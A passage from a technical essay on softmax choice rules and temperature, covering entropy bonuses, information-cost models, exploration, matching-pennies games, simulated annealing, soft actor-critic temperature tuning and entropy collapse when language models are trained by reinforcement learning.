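where Qᵢ is the immediate reward of action i plus the discounted expected value of the menu that comes next.

The exponential form comes from the condition on odds. The entropy comes from the second half of the third axiom, which is new with Pitis and matters most to the result. If the agent picks an option with probability p, removing it must lower the menu's value by some amount f(p), and f must be the same function for every menu. A menu of three options can be built up in more than one order, and its value must be the same whichever order is used. Together with the softmax odds, this leaves only f(p) = −(1/β) ln(1 − p). In the two-option example with β = 1, the agent picks the worse option 27% of the time, and removing it lowers the menu's value from 1.31 to 1, a drop of −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Removing the better option instead lowers the value from 1.31 to 0, a drop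 of −ln 0.27 = 1.31.

Ke's error-prone agent violates this condition because it values a menu at the plain average of what it will get. If all the items on a menu are equally good, removing one makes the agent no worse off, whether it had a one in two chance of picking that item (from a menu of two) or a one in ten chance (from a menu of ten).

Argmax satisfies the condition, apart from ties. It fails only monotonicity, because it gives the second-best and worst options the same probability, zero. This is a weak reason to refuse to become a maximizer, since an agent that always gets its first choice has little reason to care how often it would have taken its third rather than its fourth. Pitis treats the choice between softmax and argmax as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose, and does not use the theorem to argue against becoming a maximizer.

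Pitis also acknowledges that the axioms do not explain why choice is valuable, which the paper takes as a premise. The axioms also do not fix β, so they leave open how large the premium should be. Another difficulty with the premise is that an argmax agent that checks its estimates before every choice can change its mind too, yet its entropy is zero and the formula gives it no premium. The ability to adapt is a good reason to prefer choosing to having a lottery imposed, but it is not obviously a reason to prefer spread-out choices to sharp ones.

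Pitis suggests one approach for future work that starts from an agent that takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Under suitable conditions, repeating this may produce roughly Gumbel errors, which would give both the softmax rule and the formula for V. What the agent gets then depends heavily on what the noise represents. The agent really gets 1.31 if the noise reflects its tastes. If the noise is estimation error, the agent expects 1.31 but gets only 0.73, and the premium measures its overoptimism.

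### Two objections

Separating chance from choice removes the formal conflict with the independence axiom, but the agent then values the same gamble differently depending on who runs it. Suppose an outside device picks the better option for the agent 73% of the time. The agent values this at 0.73. If it runs the same device itself, as its way of choosing, the value is 1.31. The outcomes and odds are identical, so the extra 0.58 comes only from the agent doing the randomizing. Pitis accepts that the agent should prefer to be the source of the randomness, or at least not mind. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will not be persuaded, and no theorem about softmax will settle that disagreement. People sometimes randomize on purpose in experiments, which shows that the preference exists but not that it is reasonable.

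The other objection is that the agent values duplicates. Doubling the number of identical options adds τ ln 2 to the value of a menu, so at τ = 1 two copies of an item worth 1 are together worth 1.69. A menu with one item worth 1 and ten worth 0 has a value of 2.54. The agent would prefer that menu to a guaranteed 2.5, although it would get the item worth 1 only 21% of the time. An agent that can edit itself could exploit this without changing its temperature, by splitting one action into many trivially different versions.

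Waiting can work like an extra option too. Suppose the agent can take an item worth 1, take an item worth 0, or wait and face the same choice again, with everything later worth 10% less. Solving the equation for V at τ = 1 gives a menu value of 2.74, and the agent waits 76% of the time at each step because each delay gives it another chance to choose randomly. The option to wait reduces its expected utility from the items themselves from 0.73 to 0.56. Without discounting, the equation has no finite solution.

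Pitis finds a similar breakdown in a problem with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of the future, while the risky one gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. The best plan is to always take the safe action, which has a value of 20. A softmax agent always gives the risky action some probability, and at temperatures above about 2.6 the value of its future has no finite solution. Such an agent cannot compare keeping its temperature with lowering it. Pitis excludes these cases with an axiom under which the far future eventually stops mattering, whatever the agent does.

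The random utility view can account for duplicates. The agent likes coffee in general, so identical cups share a shock and a second cup adds nothing. The formula for M counts the cups separately only because it assumes independent shocks. But if the cups share a shock, the agent's choices no longer follow softmax over the individual cups.

For an agent that values entropy, Pitis recommends the nested logit model, in which the agent first picks a group of similar options and then an item within that group, with a separate temperature for each choice. As the temperature within a group of ten worthless copies approaches zero, the group's total probability falls to the 27% that a single copy would get. The model therefore keeps randomness between options that differ and removes it among copies. But someone must decide which options are copies, and the agent's values then depend on that decision.

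### Entropy as a hedge

The entropy bonus can be justified without treating randomness as good in itself. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) study reinforcement learning programs that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. They prove that this score equals the expected reward in a worst case, where an adversary sees the program's probabilities, but not which action it will draw, and alters the rewards within a budget. When the bonus has a weight of 1, the adversary's most damaging choice is to replace the reward r of each action with r − ln π, where π is the probability of that action. This makes common actions less rewarding relative to rare ones.

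A slightly different budget makes the two-option case easier to follow and changes every score by the same constant. The adversary may now replace each uᵢ with a new value vᵢ, provided that the average of exp(uᵢ − vᵢ) over the options is at most 1, which also allows it to leave the utilities unchanged. Against an agent that always takes the better option, it lowers that option by ln 2, and the agent gets 0.31. Against a fair coin, it cannot lower the expected score, and the agent gets 0.5. Against softmax at T = 1, its best move is to make both options worth 0.62, so the agent gets 0.62. In general, the worst case for any distribution is its score in the earlier table minus ln 2, which is why softmax at T = 1 does best.

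For a weight of τ, the matching budget lets the adversary take τ ln n from an agent that always picks the same one of n options. So τ measures how wrong the agent thinks its utilities might be. An agent that randomizes for this reason should set τ to zero once it no longer has those doubts.

Fudenberg and colleagues had already interpreted the same mathematics as describing an agent that is unsure of its own tastes and imagines that a malevolent Nature will pick them, with a penalty on Nature's choice. For softmax, Nature adds −τ ln p to the value of an option that the agent picks with probability p. It therefore adds the most to the options the agent rarely picks, which the paper compares to a fear of regret.

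The argument works only if an adversary responds to the agent's choice probabilities. If the errors in the agent's utilities do not depend on how it chooses, and it can assign them probabilities, it should average over them and take the option with the highest expected utility, because randomizing cannot do better. An agent therefore has reason to hedge this way only if it faces a real opponent or prepares for the worst case as a matter of policy.

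Robustness doesn't single out softmax either. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the set of altered rewards that an agent guards against under a family of penalties that includes the entropy bonus. The set is different for each penalty. Softmax is the right hedge if the possible errors in the reward are the ones the entropy bonus guards against, and an agent would need some reason to think they are.

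The experiments are encouraging within those limits. Eysenbach and Levine trained a simulated robot arm to put a peg into a hole, then searched for the small shift in the hole's position that hurt performance most. With shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the program trained with the entropy bonus still succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the program trained on reward alone always took the same one. Both failed at larger shifts. In another task, the researchers pushed an object off course partway through, and only the program with the largest entropy weight could handle the bigger disturbances.

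These programs could not retrain once the disturbance appeared. An agent that could notice the change and replan would have less use for alternative routes learned in advance. The guarantee that covers changes in the environment, rather than changes in the reward, also requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one the designer cares about.

Some entropy can protect an agent against a wrong reward, but too much can reduce the benefit. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) reports tests of programs that learned from a deliberately altered reward and were then scored on the true one. In two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and running, programs trained with a moderate entropy weight scored higher than those trained with none, but scores fell when the weight was raised too far.

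## The case for lowering it at a price: randomness as a saving on thought

Picking the best option every time can take a lot of work. A firm could interview candidates for months to be sure of hiring the best one, but it would usually do better to stop early and accept some risk of hiring the second best. An agent that chooses randomly for this reason would be more precise if precision took less work. Given how much work precision takes now, its temperature is already right, so it would leave its choice rule alone and try to reduce the work required.

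### What the agent pays for

Suppose the agent has a default distribution q, which is how it would choose without any thought, and pays a price λ for each unit of KL divergence between its actual choices p and the default. It maximizes

Σ pᵢuᵢ − λD(p‖q)

Take options worth 1 and 0 and an even default. Raising the chance p of the better option gains utility at a rate of 1 and adds to the cost at a rate of λ ln(p/(1 − p)). The agent stops where the two rates are equal, so its odds of picking the better option are exp(1/λ). That is softmax at T = λ. For any options and any default, the best distribution is

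pᵢ = qᵢ exp(uᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(uⱼ/λ)

which is the ordinary softmax rule when the default is even.

At least three lines of work arrive at this formula, but the cost represents something different in each. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat it as the cost of physical change, since anything that decides is a physical object whose state changes as it decides. They assume that the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, that successive costs add up, and that a less probable result costs more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions, so reaching a result of probability p costs −λ ln p. In one of their examples, a piston pushes a gas molecule into a chosen fraction p of a box, which takes work proportional to −ln p and to the temperature of the surroundings.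 Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information but takes different amounts of work, so λ depends on the machinery. The default is how the agent would behave before considering the utilities.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, by Matějka and McKay, models an agent that does not know what each option is worth but can investigate before choosing. Investigating reduces its payoff by λ times the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs, which is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions it would need. The default is how often the agent picks each option on average across all the situations it thinks possible. If the options look alike beforehand, the default gives each the same probability, and the agent follows softmax at T = λ.

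In Mattsson and Weibull's 2002 model, an agent knows what its options are worth, but it takes effort to avoid mistakes when choosing among them. Costain and Nakov (2012), in *Logit price dynamics*, apply the same measure of effort to firms that set retail prices. Choosing completely at random takes no effort, and choosing one of n options with certainty takes λ ln n, so an agent that makes no effort is equally likely to choose any option.

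### Sharper choices at the same price

The table shows what the agent would get by acting at various temperatures while the price stays at 1. The two options are worth 1 and 0, and the default gives them equal probability.

| Temperature | Expected utility | Information cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no thought) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.030 | 0.592 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
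| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.553 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

Acting as if T = 0.5 would raise the agent's expected utility by 0.150 but increase its penalty for thought by 0.217, so it keeps T = 1. As with an agent that values entropy, acting on any distribution other than the best one lowers expected utility minus the penalty by λ times the KL divergence from the best one.

Argmax scores worse here than not thinking at all. In Matějka and McKay's version of the model, finding out for certain which of two options is better takes one full yes-or-no question, which deducts ln 2, or 0.69, from the agent's score at the rate used here. A guess would be right half the time anyway, so the answer adds only 0.5 to the expected score. The agent does better with an unreliable hint, for which the deduction is about a sixth as large.

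### What a lower price is worth

If the agent always chooses as well as it can at the current price, its value is

V = λ ln Σ qᵢ exp(uᵢ/λ)

Ortega and Braun show that V rises from the average utility of the default, when the price of precision is prohibitively high, to the utility of the best option, when the price is zero. In the example, V is 0.562 at a price of 2, 0.620 at 1, 0.717 at 0.5 and 1 at 0. So an agent that refuses to sharpen its choices at a price of 1 would still prefer a lower price, and would sharpen them if it got one.

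The rate of gain follows from a short argument. When the price falls slightly, the agent saves that amount on every unit of information it already buys. It will also buy a little more, but this adds almost nothing to the gain, because the agent was already buying the best amount. So

dV/dλ = −D(p‖q)

and the gain per unit of price reduction is the KL divergence itself. It is 0.11 at price 1 and approaches 0.69 as the price nears zero. Each cut is worth more than the one before because the agent buys more information when information is cheaper.

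By contrast, an agent that acquires no information gains nothing from a small cut in the price of information. Suppose Matějka and McKay's agent knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and is 90% sure which is which. Their formulas imply that at any price above about 0.46 it will not investigate and will always take the likelier option, so its expected utility is 0.9 whether the price is 2 or 0.5. Below 0.46 it starts to check, and its behaviour becomes more varied because it sometimes takes the other option.

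If precision were free, the agent would lose nothing to thinking or to mistakes. At price 1 in the even case, it loses 0.11 to thinking and 0.27 to mistakes, which together make up the gap between 0.62 and 1. When Costain and Nakov fitted their model to data on price changes, their simulated firms spent more on making decisions than they lost through imperfect ones, about 0.9% of revenue compared with about 0.5%. If its competitors' behaviour did not change, such a firm would therefore pay at most about 1.4% of its revenue for perfect decisions.

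Whether the agent should act on these gains depends on what λ measures. If λ reflects the speed of the agent's hardware or the energy it uses, cutting it doesn't change the agent's utility function, so 0.717 is better than 0.620 by the agent's present standard. If λ instead measures how much the agent dislikes thinking, halving it would change what the agent wants. The present agent would still count its successor's effort at the old rate, so it would score the successor at 0.553 and refuse the change.

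The two cases can be hard to separate in people. *Strategic Mistakes* (Flynn and Sastry, 2023) includes a model in which precision becomes harder as incomes fall, prompted by experiments in which people made worse decisions when they were poor. I would count this as a hardware case, because someone relieved of financial strain could think more clearly without wanting different things.

### Where the agent stops

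Lowering the price will usually cost something too, such as better equipment or training. Suppose that each unit of β, which is 1/λ, costs 0.05. In terms of β, the rate of gain is

dV/dβ = D(p‖q)/β²

so the agent stops where D/β² equals 0.05. In the two-option example, this happens at a β of about 3.28, or T near 0.31, where the agent picks the better option 96% of the time. Multiplying both sides of the stopping condition by β shows that the cost of reaching this β from zero equals what the agent then pays for information. Each is about 0.16.

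The rate of gain is highest at β = 0, where it is 0.125, and falls as β rises. If a unit of β costs more than 0.125, the agent won't raise β at all. An agent already at β = 1 will stay there if the next unit costs more than 0.111.

A fixed penalty per unit of β makes sense if precision comes from search. Ortega and Braun compare β to the number of options that an agent draws at random before keeping the best one. If two options are equally likely to be drawn, two draws include the better one 75% of the time, which matches softmax at β = 1.10, and each further draw adds between 0.69 and 0.85 to β. Each extra draw helps less than the one before, so an agent penalized for every draw should eventually stop. In their example, with ten possible values and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is 35.

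For an agent of this kind, the draws may account for all the effort of thinking, with nothing further deducted for information. Its expected utility then rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of utility, as it does for an error-prone agent. If the effort takes away 0.05 of utility per unit of β, the agent would stop lowering its temperature at about 0.35.

These figures assume that the agent pays for the improvement and uses it once. If it pays once and then faces 100 similar choices, the cost per choice is a hundredth as large and it stops near T = 0.027. At low temperatures, D is close to ln n when the default is even, so the stopping point is roughly

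T ≈ √(c / (N ln n))

where c is the cost of a unit of β and N is the number of choices. A hundred times as many choices therefore lowers the temperature to about a tenth. A long-lived agent would end up very close to argmax, though never at it, because a temperature of zero requires an infinite β.

The argument so far ignores the effort of the calculation itself, which is awkward in a theory about the effort of thinking. Ortega and Braun point out that an agent that worked out the ideal trade-off between utility and effort would have to solve a harder problem than the one it was trying to save effort on. Their solution is that the agent must not reason about its constraints. It searches until its resources run out, and only an observer describes the result as a trade-off. An agent deciding whether to change the rate at which it trades utility for precision can't avoid the problem this way,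 since it has to compare rates. But it may need to do so only once for thousands of later choices, so the extra thought could still save effort overall.

### When it would go all the way to argmax

If lowering its temperature takes no extra computation, the agent lowers it to zero. Otherwise, how far the agent lowers it, if at all, depends on how the required computation increases as the temperature falls.

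Suppose the agent starts at price 1 and pays k for each unit of price it removes, so that reaching zero costs k in total. Each equal cut is worth more than the last but costs the same, so stopping partway is never best. Cutting the price to zero gains 0.380, so the agent does it if k is below that. At k = 0.2, however, the first small cut gains only 0.111 per unit of price removed, which is less than it costs. An agent that could change only in small steps would therefore stay at price 1, while one that could jump straight to zero would become a maximizer. If each halving of the price costs the same amount instead, the agent always stops short of zero, because no number of halvings reaches it.

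Ortega and Braun's example of a confined molecule suggests that making choices more precise may always take some energy. The work needed to confine the molecule is proportional to the temperature of its surroundings, so it is zero only at absolute zero. The minimum energy could still be far too small to affect most choices.

An agent can reach argmax with a finite upgrade if it faces a limit on information instead of a price. Matějka and McKay also consider an agent that can process only a fixed amount of information, in which case λ becomes the value of a little more capacity. In the even two-option example, a capacity of one yes-or-no question per choice is enough to find the better option every time.

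If the same option is best every time, the agent can change its default instead of lowering its temperature. If its default is always to take the better option, it scores 1 whatever the price of departing from the default, because it never has to depart. This amounts to forming a habit, which works badly when the best option varies, because a fixed default can't follow the changes.

Whether the agent can stop randomizing also depends on the shape of the cost. With a KL cost, it always leaves some probability on worse options while the price is positive, because the marginal cost of reducing that probability rises without limit as it approaches zero. Flynn (2024), in *Lecture 1*, contrasts this with a quadratic cost, under which an agent may give some options zero probability. Melo (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, works out when an agent with quadratic attention costs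 will choose the best option with certainty. Applied to the two-option example, Melo's formula gives the better option a probability of 75% at price 1 and 100% at any price of 0.5 or less, so this agent could behave as a maximizer while thought still costs something.

It would no longer be a softmax agent, though. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) extends Matějka and McKay's analysis to a wider family of information costs, but notes that the simple link they found to softmax had not carried over to the other costs in the literature. So the conclusion that a softmax agent never quite reaches argmax at a positive price depends on measuring information by KL divergence.

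### The same choices with the opposite slope

With an even default over n options, the KL divergence is ln n minus the entropy. Substituting this into the agent's score gives

Σ pᵢuᵢ − λD(p‖q) = Σ pᵢuᵢ + λH(p) − λ ln n

The first two terms on the right are the score of an agent with an entropy bonus of weight λ. The last term is the same for every p, so it doesn't affect the choice. When T = λ for both agents, they therefore choose identically from every menu, but the values they assign to a menu differ by T ln n. The values for a menu with two options worth 1 and 0 are as follows.

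| Temperature | Chance of the better option | Value with an entropy bonus | T ln 2 | Value with an information cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 1.948 | 1.386 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.313 | 0.693 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 1.063 | 0.347 | 0.717 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As T falls from 2 to 0, the value with a bonus falls from 1.948 to 1, while the value with a cost rises from 0.562 to 1. The slope with respect to T is the entropy H for the bonus and H − ln n for the cost. Entropy is always between 0 and ln n, so the first slope is never negative and the second is never positive.

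One café takes 20 cents off the price of a coffee if customers bring their own cup, and another adds 20 cents if they don't. If customers care only about the money, they have the same reason to bring a cup to either café. But raising both amounts to 50 cents makes the first café cheaper for people who bring a cup, and the second more expensive for people who don't.

An agent with an entropy bonus gets no bonus for a certain choice and a larger one as its choice becomes more random. An agent with an information cost gets no penalty for spreading its choice evenly over the n options and a larger one as its choice becomes more precise. The zero points of the two scales are T ln n apart, so T ln n is both the largest bonus the first agent can earn and the largest penalty the second can face. Raising T increases both.

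The distance also grows with the number of options. At T = 1, the earlier menu with one item worth 1 and ten worth 0 has a value of 2.54 with the bonus and 0.15 with the cost.

By the present standard, the agent with the bonus should ignore the higher values at higher temperatures. The agent with the cost can accept the values in its own column as they stand, if that cost comes from its hardware.

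Flynn and Sastry draw a similar contrast between entropy costs and random utility. Both can produce identical choices, but under entropy costs the agent uses real resources to avoid mistakes, while under random utility its random choices are the best ones for it at the time. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell whether the agent would give up resources to lower its temperature.

With an uneven default, the two agents no longer make the same choices. If the default gives the better option only a 10% chance, the agent with an information cost picks it 23% of the time at price 1, while the agent with an entropy bonus still picks it 73% of the time. But for any fixed default, the first agent still gains at rate D(p‖q) as the price of information falls, so a lower price never makes it worse off.

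## The case for keeping some of it: exploration, opponents and search

Randomness can be useful to an agent even if the agent does not value it in itself and precision takes no extra resources. Choosing randomly makes the agent hard to predict and sometimes leads it to try options it would otherwise reject based on its own estimates. But these benefits are reasons to keep a nonzero temperature only if the agent has no better way to get them.

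### Playing against someone who adapts

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an opponent has learned how often an agent shows heads. If the agent shows heads 73% of the time, the opponent can limit it to winning 27% of rounds. If the agent always shows heads, the opponent can win every round. If the agent tosses a fair coin, it wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does.

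*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two reinforcement learning programs in a game of this kind. The program enters a room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. In one room, a "foe" estimates the program's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward in the box the program is least likely to open. In another, a "friend" makes the same estimate but puts the reward in the box the program is most likely to open. In a third, the reward's location is random. The researchers trained each program separately in each room.

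One of the programs, Rainbow, takes the action it rates highest, except when it moves at random to explore. In the foe's room, it learned to walk up to the wall and keep bumping into it until a random move carried it left or right. This worked reasonably well while random moves were common. But the researchers had scheduled the exploration rate to fall from 1 to 0.01 over 900,000 steps, and once it was that low the program did badly. With an exploration rate of 0.01 and two of the four directions leading sideways, a useful random move comes about once in 200 steps. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so about 60% of episodes would end before the program reached either box.

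The other program, A2C, learns a probability for each action. It settled on a random policy in the foe's room and performed almost optimally in all three rooms. The researchers had lowered its entropy bonus too, to 0.01 or zero, so it probably kept randomizing because doing so earned reward.

In the friend's room, the best policy is to pick the same box every time, because randomness would make the choice harder for the friend to predict.

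### Players who choose their own precision

*Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) models players who set their own temperatures. Each player first chooses a precision, β, and gives up some utility for it. Each then chooses moves with probabilities that are the softmax response to everyone else's. When choosing β, a player takes the other players' behaviour as given.

Under that assumption, each player faces an ordinary decision problem, so the gain from a little more precision is again the variance of utility, and players stop short of argmax only because they must give up some utility to be more precise. In the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies, heads and tails are equally good, so the variance is zero and more precision gains a player nothing. Players who must give up utility for precision will therefore choose none, and will play heads and tails with equal probability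 because they are completely imprecise.

Friedman's doctoral thesis, *Stochasticity in Games*, compares this model with one of fixed precision, using versions of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. In a game of this kind, the agent might get 4 for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise, while its opponent gets 1 whenever the coins differ. If both choose at T = 1, the softmax rule gives an outcome in which the agent shows heads 72% of the time, the opponent shows heads 39% of the time, and the agent earns 1.30 a round on average. If the opponent kept showing heads 39% of the time, the agent could earn 1.56 by always showing heads. An agent that reasons like Friedman's players would therefore lower its temperature to zero if the payoff penalty for precision were small enough.

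Precision can also stop play from settling down. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) argues that in some games softmax responses converge well only when β is below some limit, and that this limits how much players can learn. If both players in the game above have the same temperature and each keeps responding to the other's latest frequencies, their play settles down at temperatures above about 0.66. At lower temperatures, it moves away from the equilibrium and keeps cycling.

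### Why learners start hot

An agent that is still learning what its options are worth can gain from trying ones that look worse. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 40% chance of giving 1 every time and a 60% chance of giving 0 every time. For a single choice, the known option is better, since the unknown one is worth only 0.4 on average. But over ten choices, an agent that tries the unknown option once and then sticks with whichever is better gets 6.7 on average, while one that never tries it gets 5. A softmax agent will eventually try the unknown option because it gives every option some probability, whereas an agent that always maximizes the expected reward of its present choice never will.

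The information is worth less as fewer choices remain. In this example, the unknown option is worth trying with two choices left but not with one. So it makes sense for a learner to start at a high temperature and then lower it. Leike and colleagues did this with both of their programs. They found that starting A2C with a chosen entropy weight and then lowering it gave a policy that was less random and got more reward.

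### Cooling too fast

Simulated annealing searches a huge number of arrangements for the one that minimizes some quantity, such as the length of a route through a set of cities. At each step, the program considers a small random change. It accepts any change that doesn't increase the quantity, and accepts one that increases it by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape from a local minimum, an arrangement that is better than its neighbours but may not be the best overall. The temperature falls as the search goes on.

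Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) explain in *Simulated Annealing* that if the temperature stays constant and proposed changes are equally likely in both directions, the search eventually divides its time among arrangements in softmax proportions, with the negative of the quantity being minimized as the utility. At a very low temperature, the search would therefore spend nearly all its time at the best arrangement in the long run, but it could take far too long to get there.

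How slowly must the search cool? Hajek answered this in 1988 in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*. Suppose the temperature at step t is

T = c / ln(1 + t)

and let d be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not the best arrangement, meaning the rise in cost needed to get out of it. The chance that the search is at a best arrangement approaches 1 if c is at least d, and does not if c is smaller.

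Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis sketch the reason. Each attempt to climb out succeeds with probability of about exp(−d/T), which under this schedule is about 1/t^(d/c). If c is at least d, these probabilities add up to infinity over the whole search, so the search keeps escaping. If c is smaller, their sum is finite and the search can get stuck for good. For example, if c is half of d, the probability at step t is about 1/t². The probabilities for all steps after the hundredth add up to about 0.01, so a search still trapped at that point has about a 1% chance of ever getting out.

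The safe schedule is extremely slow because halving the temperature requires squaring the number of steps. If reaching a given temperature takes a thousand steps, reaching half that temperature takes a million.

An agent that set its temperature to zero in the middle of such a search would be cooling as fast as possible, and could get stuck in a poor local minimum. But the theorem is a weak guide to how much randomness to keep. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out that the known guarantees on speed involve constants so large that they don't show that annealing is better than checking every arrangement. In 1992 they also saw no convincing theoretical argument for cooling gradually rather than holding the temperature constant. In practice, the choice of schedule changed solution quality by as much as 10% on one problem, dividing a network into two parts.

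They also recommend keeping a record of the best arrangement found so far. With such a record, the agent can choose its final answer by argmax, however random the search is. The search and the final choice then have separate temperatures, so the agent can keep the first high while lowering the second to zero.

### Randomizing on purpose

A maximizer can get most of these benefits without choosing noisily. Tossing a coin to decide is another option, and a maximizer will take it if it has the highest expected utility. In the gridworld experiment, it would randomize against the foe and stick to one box with the friend. With ten choices between the known and unknown options, it would try the unknown one first and never choose it again if it turned out to be bad. It could also run simulated annealing as a tool. A softmax agent would get some of the same benefits, but it would also make mistakes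 when randomness doesn't help.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, rely on a related fact about sequences of decisions. If an agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, a policy without randomness can achieve the highest expected return. So the usefulness of randomness justifies a positive temperature only if the agent cannot randomize deliberately, or cannot do so in the right way.

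Rainbow's learned policy always picked one action, so exploration noise was its only source of randomness. If it could have set its own exploration rate, it should have kept the rate high in the foe's room. An agent that could base its choice on a coin flip, or on any number the opponent can't guess, would not need a high exploration rate.

Limited memory can also make randomness useful. Neither program in the experiment could remember earlier rounds, and without memory an agent can't expect to find the foe's reward more than half the time. Leike and colleagues describe a foe that keeps a running tally of the agent's past choices and puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to open. An agent that kept the same tally could open that box and win nearly every time, without any randomness.

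A forgetful driver has a similar problem. The driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has already gone by. Always exiting and never exiting both fail, while exiting with probability one half at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best possible. A maximizer can do this if it chooses among whole policies, including random ones, but not if it must pick one fixed action for each thing it sees.

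The most interesting exception is an opponent that responds to how the agent is built. The table below uses the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 again, with the opponent's temperature still at 1. The middle column assumes that the opponent keeps showing heads 39% of the time, and the last column assumes that the opponent adapts to the agent's temperature.

| Agent's temperature | Earnings if the opponent does not adapt | Earnings if it does |
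|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.08 |

At temperature zero, the agent always shows heads. The opponent comes to expect this and shows heads only 27% of the time, which cuts the agent's earnings to 1.08. The agent's best temperature is about 1.7, where it shows heads 66% of the time.

A maximizer can't get the same result by tossing a weighted coin at the moment of choice. If the opponent expected it to show heads 66% of the time, heads would be worth 1.68 to it and tails 0.58. It would ignore the coin and show heads, and an opponent who knew how it was built would predict this. The maximizer has to commit in advance, and editing its own choice rule is one way to do that. So in this game a maximizer would raise its temperature from zero, as long as the opponent could see the change.

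This game gives the agent a reason to keep a positive temperature, but a narrow one. The agent would do better to commit to a 66/34 split in this game and maximize everywhere else. The benefit also depends on the opponent being noisy. If the opponent always makes its best response, then in the only equilibrium the agent shows heads half the time and earns 0.8, at any temperature.

### Systems that tune their temperature to a target

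Some learning systems already have their temperature adjusted automatically. Soft actor-critic, the method in Haarnoja and colleagues' paper, trains a program to maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. Designers originally had to find a good weight for the bonus on each task, because the right weight depends on the scale of the reward, and that scale can change as the program improves. In the 2018 version, designers instead choose a minimum average entropy, and training adjusts the temperature to meet it:

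new T = old T − η × (entropy − target)

where η is a small step size. If the program's choices are more random than the target, the temperature falls. If they are less random, it rises. Only the average has to meet the target, so the program can be nearly certain in some situations and highly random in others.

The standard entropy target is −1 per action dimension, or −6 in total for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. (Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous.) If a motor command can be anything from −1 to 1, choosing uniformly over the whole range gives an entropy of 0.69, and choosing uniformly over about 18% of it gives −1, so the target corresponds to a modest amount of variation.

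Training, rather than the program, sets the temperature here, and the designers set the target that training aims for. Haarnoja and colleagues expected the entropy to stay at the minimum they had imposed, since the policy with the highest return would have no randomness. If training had adjusted the temperature for reward alone, nothing would have kept the temperature above zero once the program had finished learning.

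The results suggest that the randomness was useful during training. The automatic version worked well on all the simulated tasks without separate tuning for each. A four-legged robot learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, and could then climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and go down steps without further training. Haarnoja and colleagues credit the entropy bonus for this, though they didn't test a robot trained without one on the same obstacles. When they scored programs on the simulated tasks, they switched off the randomness and used the average action.

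Automatic tuning is still the usual practice, according to the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which gives the same target. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining the entropy of a whole trajectory (the full sequence of a program's choices), whereas the usual method constrains the average entropy of single choices.

### Language models that lose their randomness in training

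When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, entropy often falls even though nobody has lowered the temperature. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop. Training makes successful answers more likely, which concentrates the model's choices. The model then samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so its choices become even more concentrated.

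The earlier formula for the gain from precision helps explain the first step. Suppose a model gives each token a score zᵢ and chooses by softmax over βzᵢ, and that choosing token i earns a reward rᵢ. Then expected reward V changes with β at the rate

dV/dβ = Σ pᵢrᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

where z̄ is the average score under the model's own choices. This is the covariance between score and reward, so it is positive whenever the tokens that the model scores higher also tend to earn more. Training on reward alone therefore tends to sharpen a model that is already mostly right.

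Training can make the agent's choices less random without changing the temperature T, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving T. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports evidence that raising the sampling temperature delays the loss of entropy but doesn't prevent it, possibly because training offsets the higher temperature with larger scores.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether losing entropy does any harm. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its entropy quickly collapsed, and its accuracy on a competition test, AIME 2024, rose sharply and then levelled off. In another run, they measured the model's entropy before training and added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below that level, strengthening the bonus until entropy recovered.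 Accuracy kept rising and ended higher than in the first run. The collapse also made the model overconfident, with a smaller gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers.

Other methods restrict the updates that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for a training framework, reports that two such methods beat standard training by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

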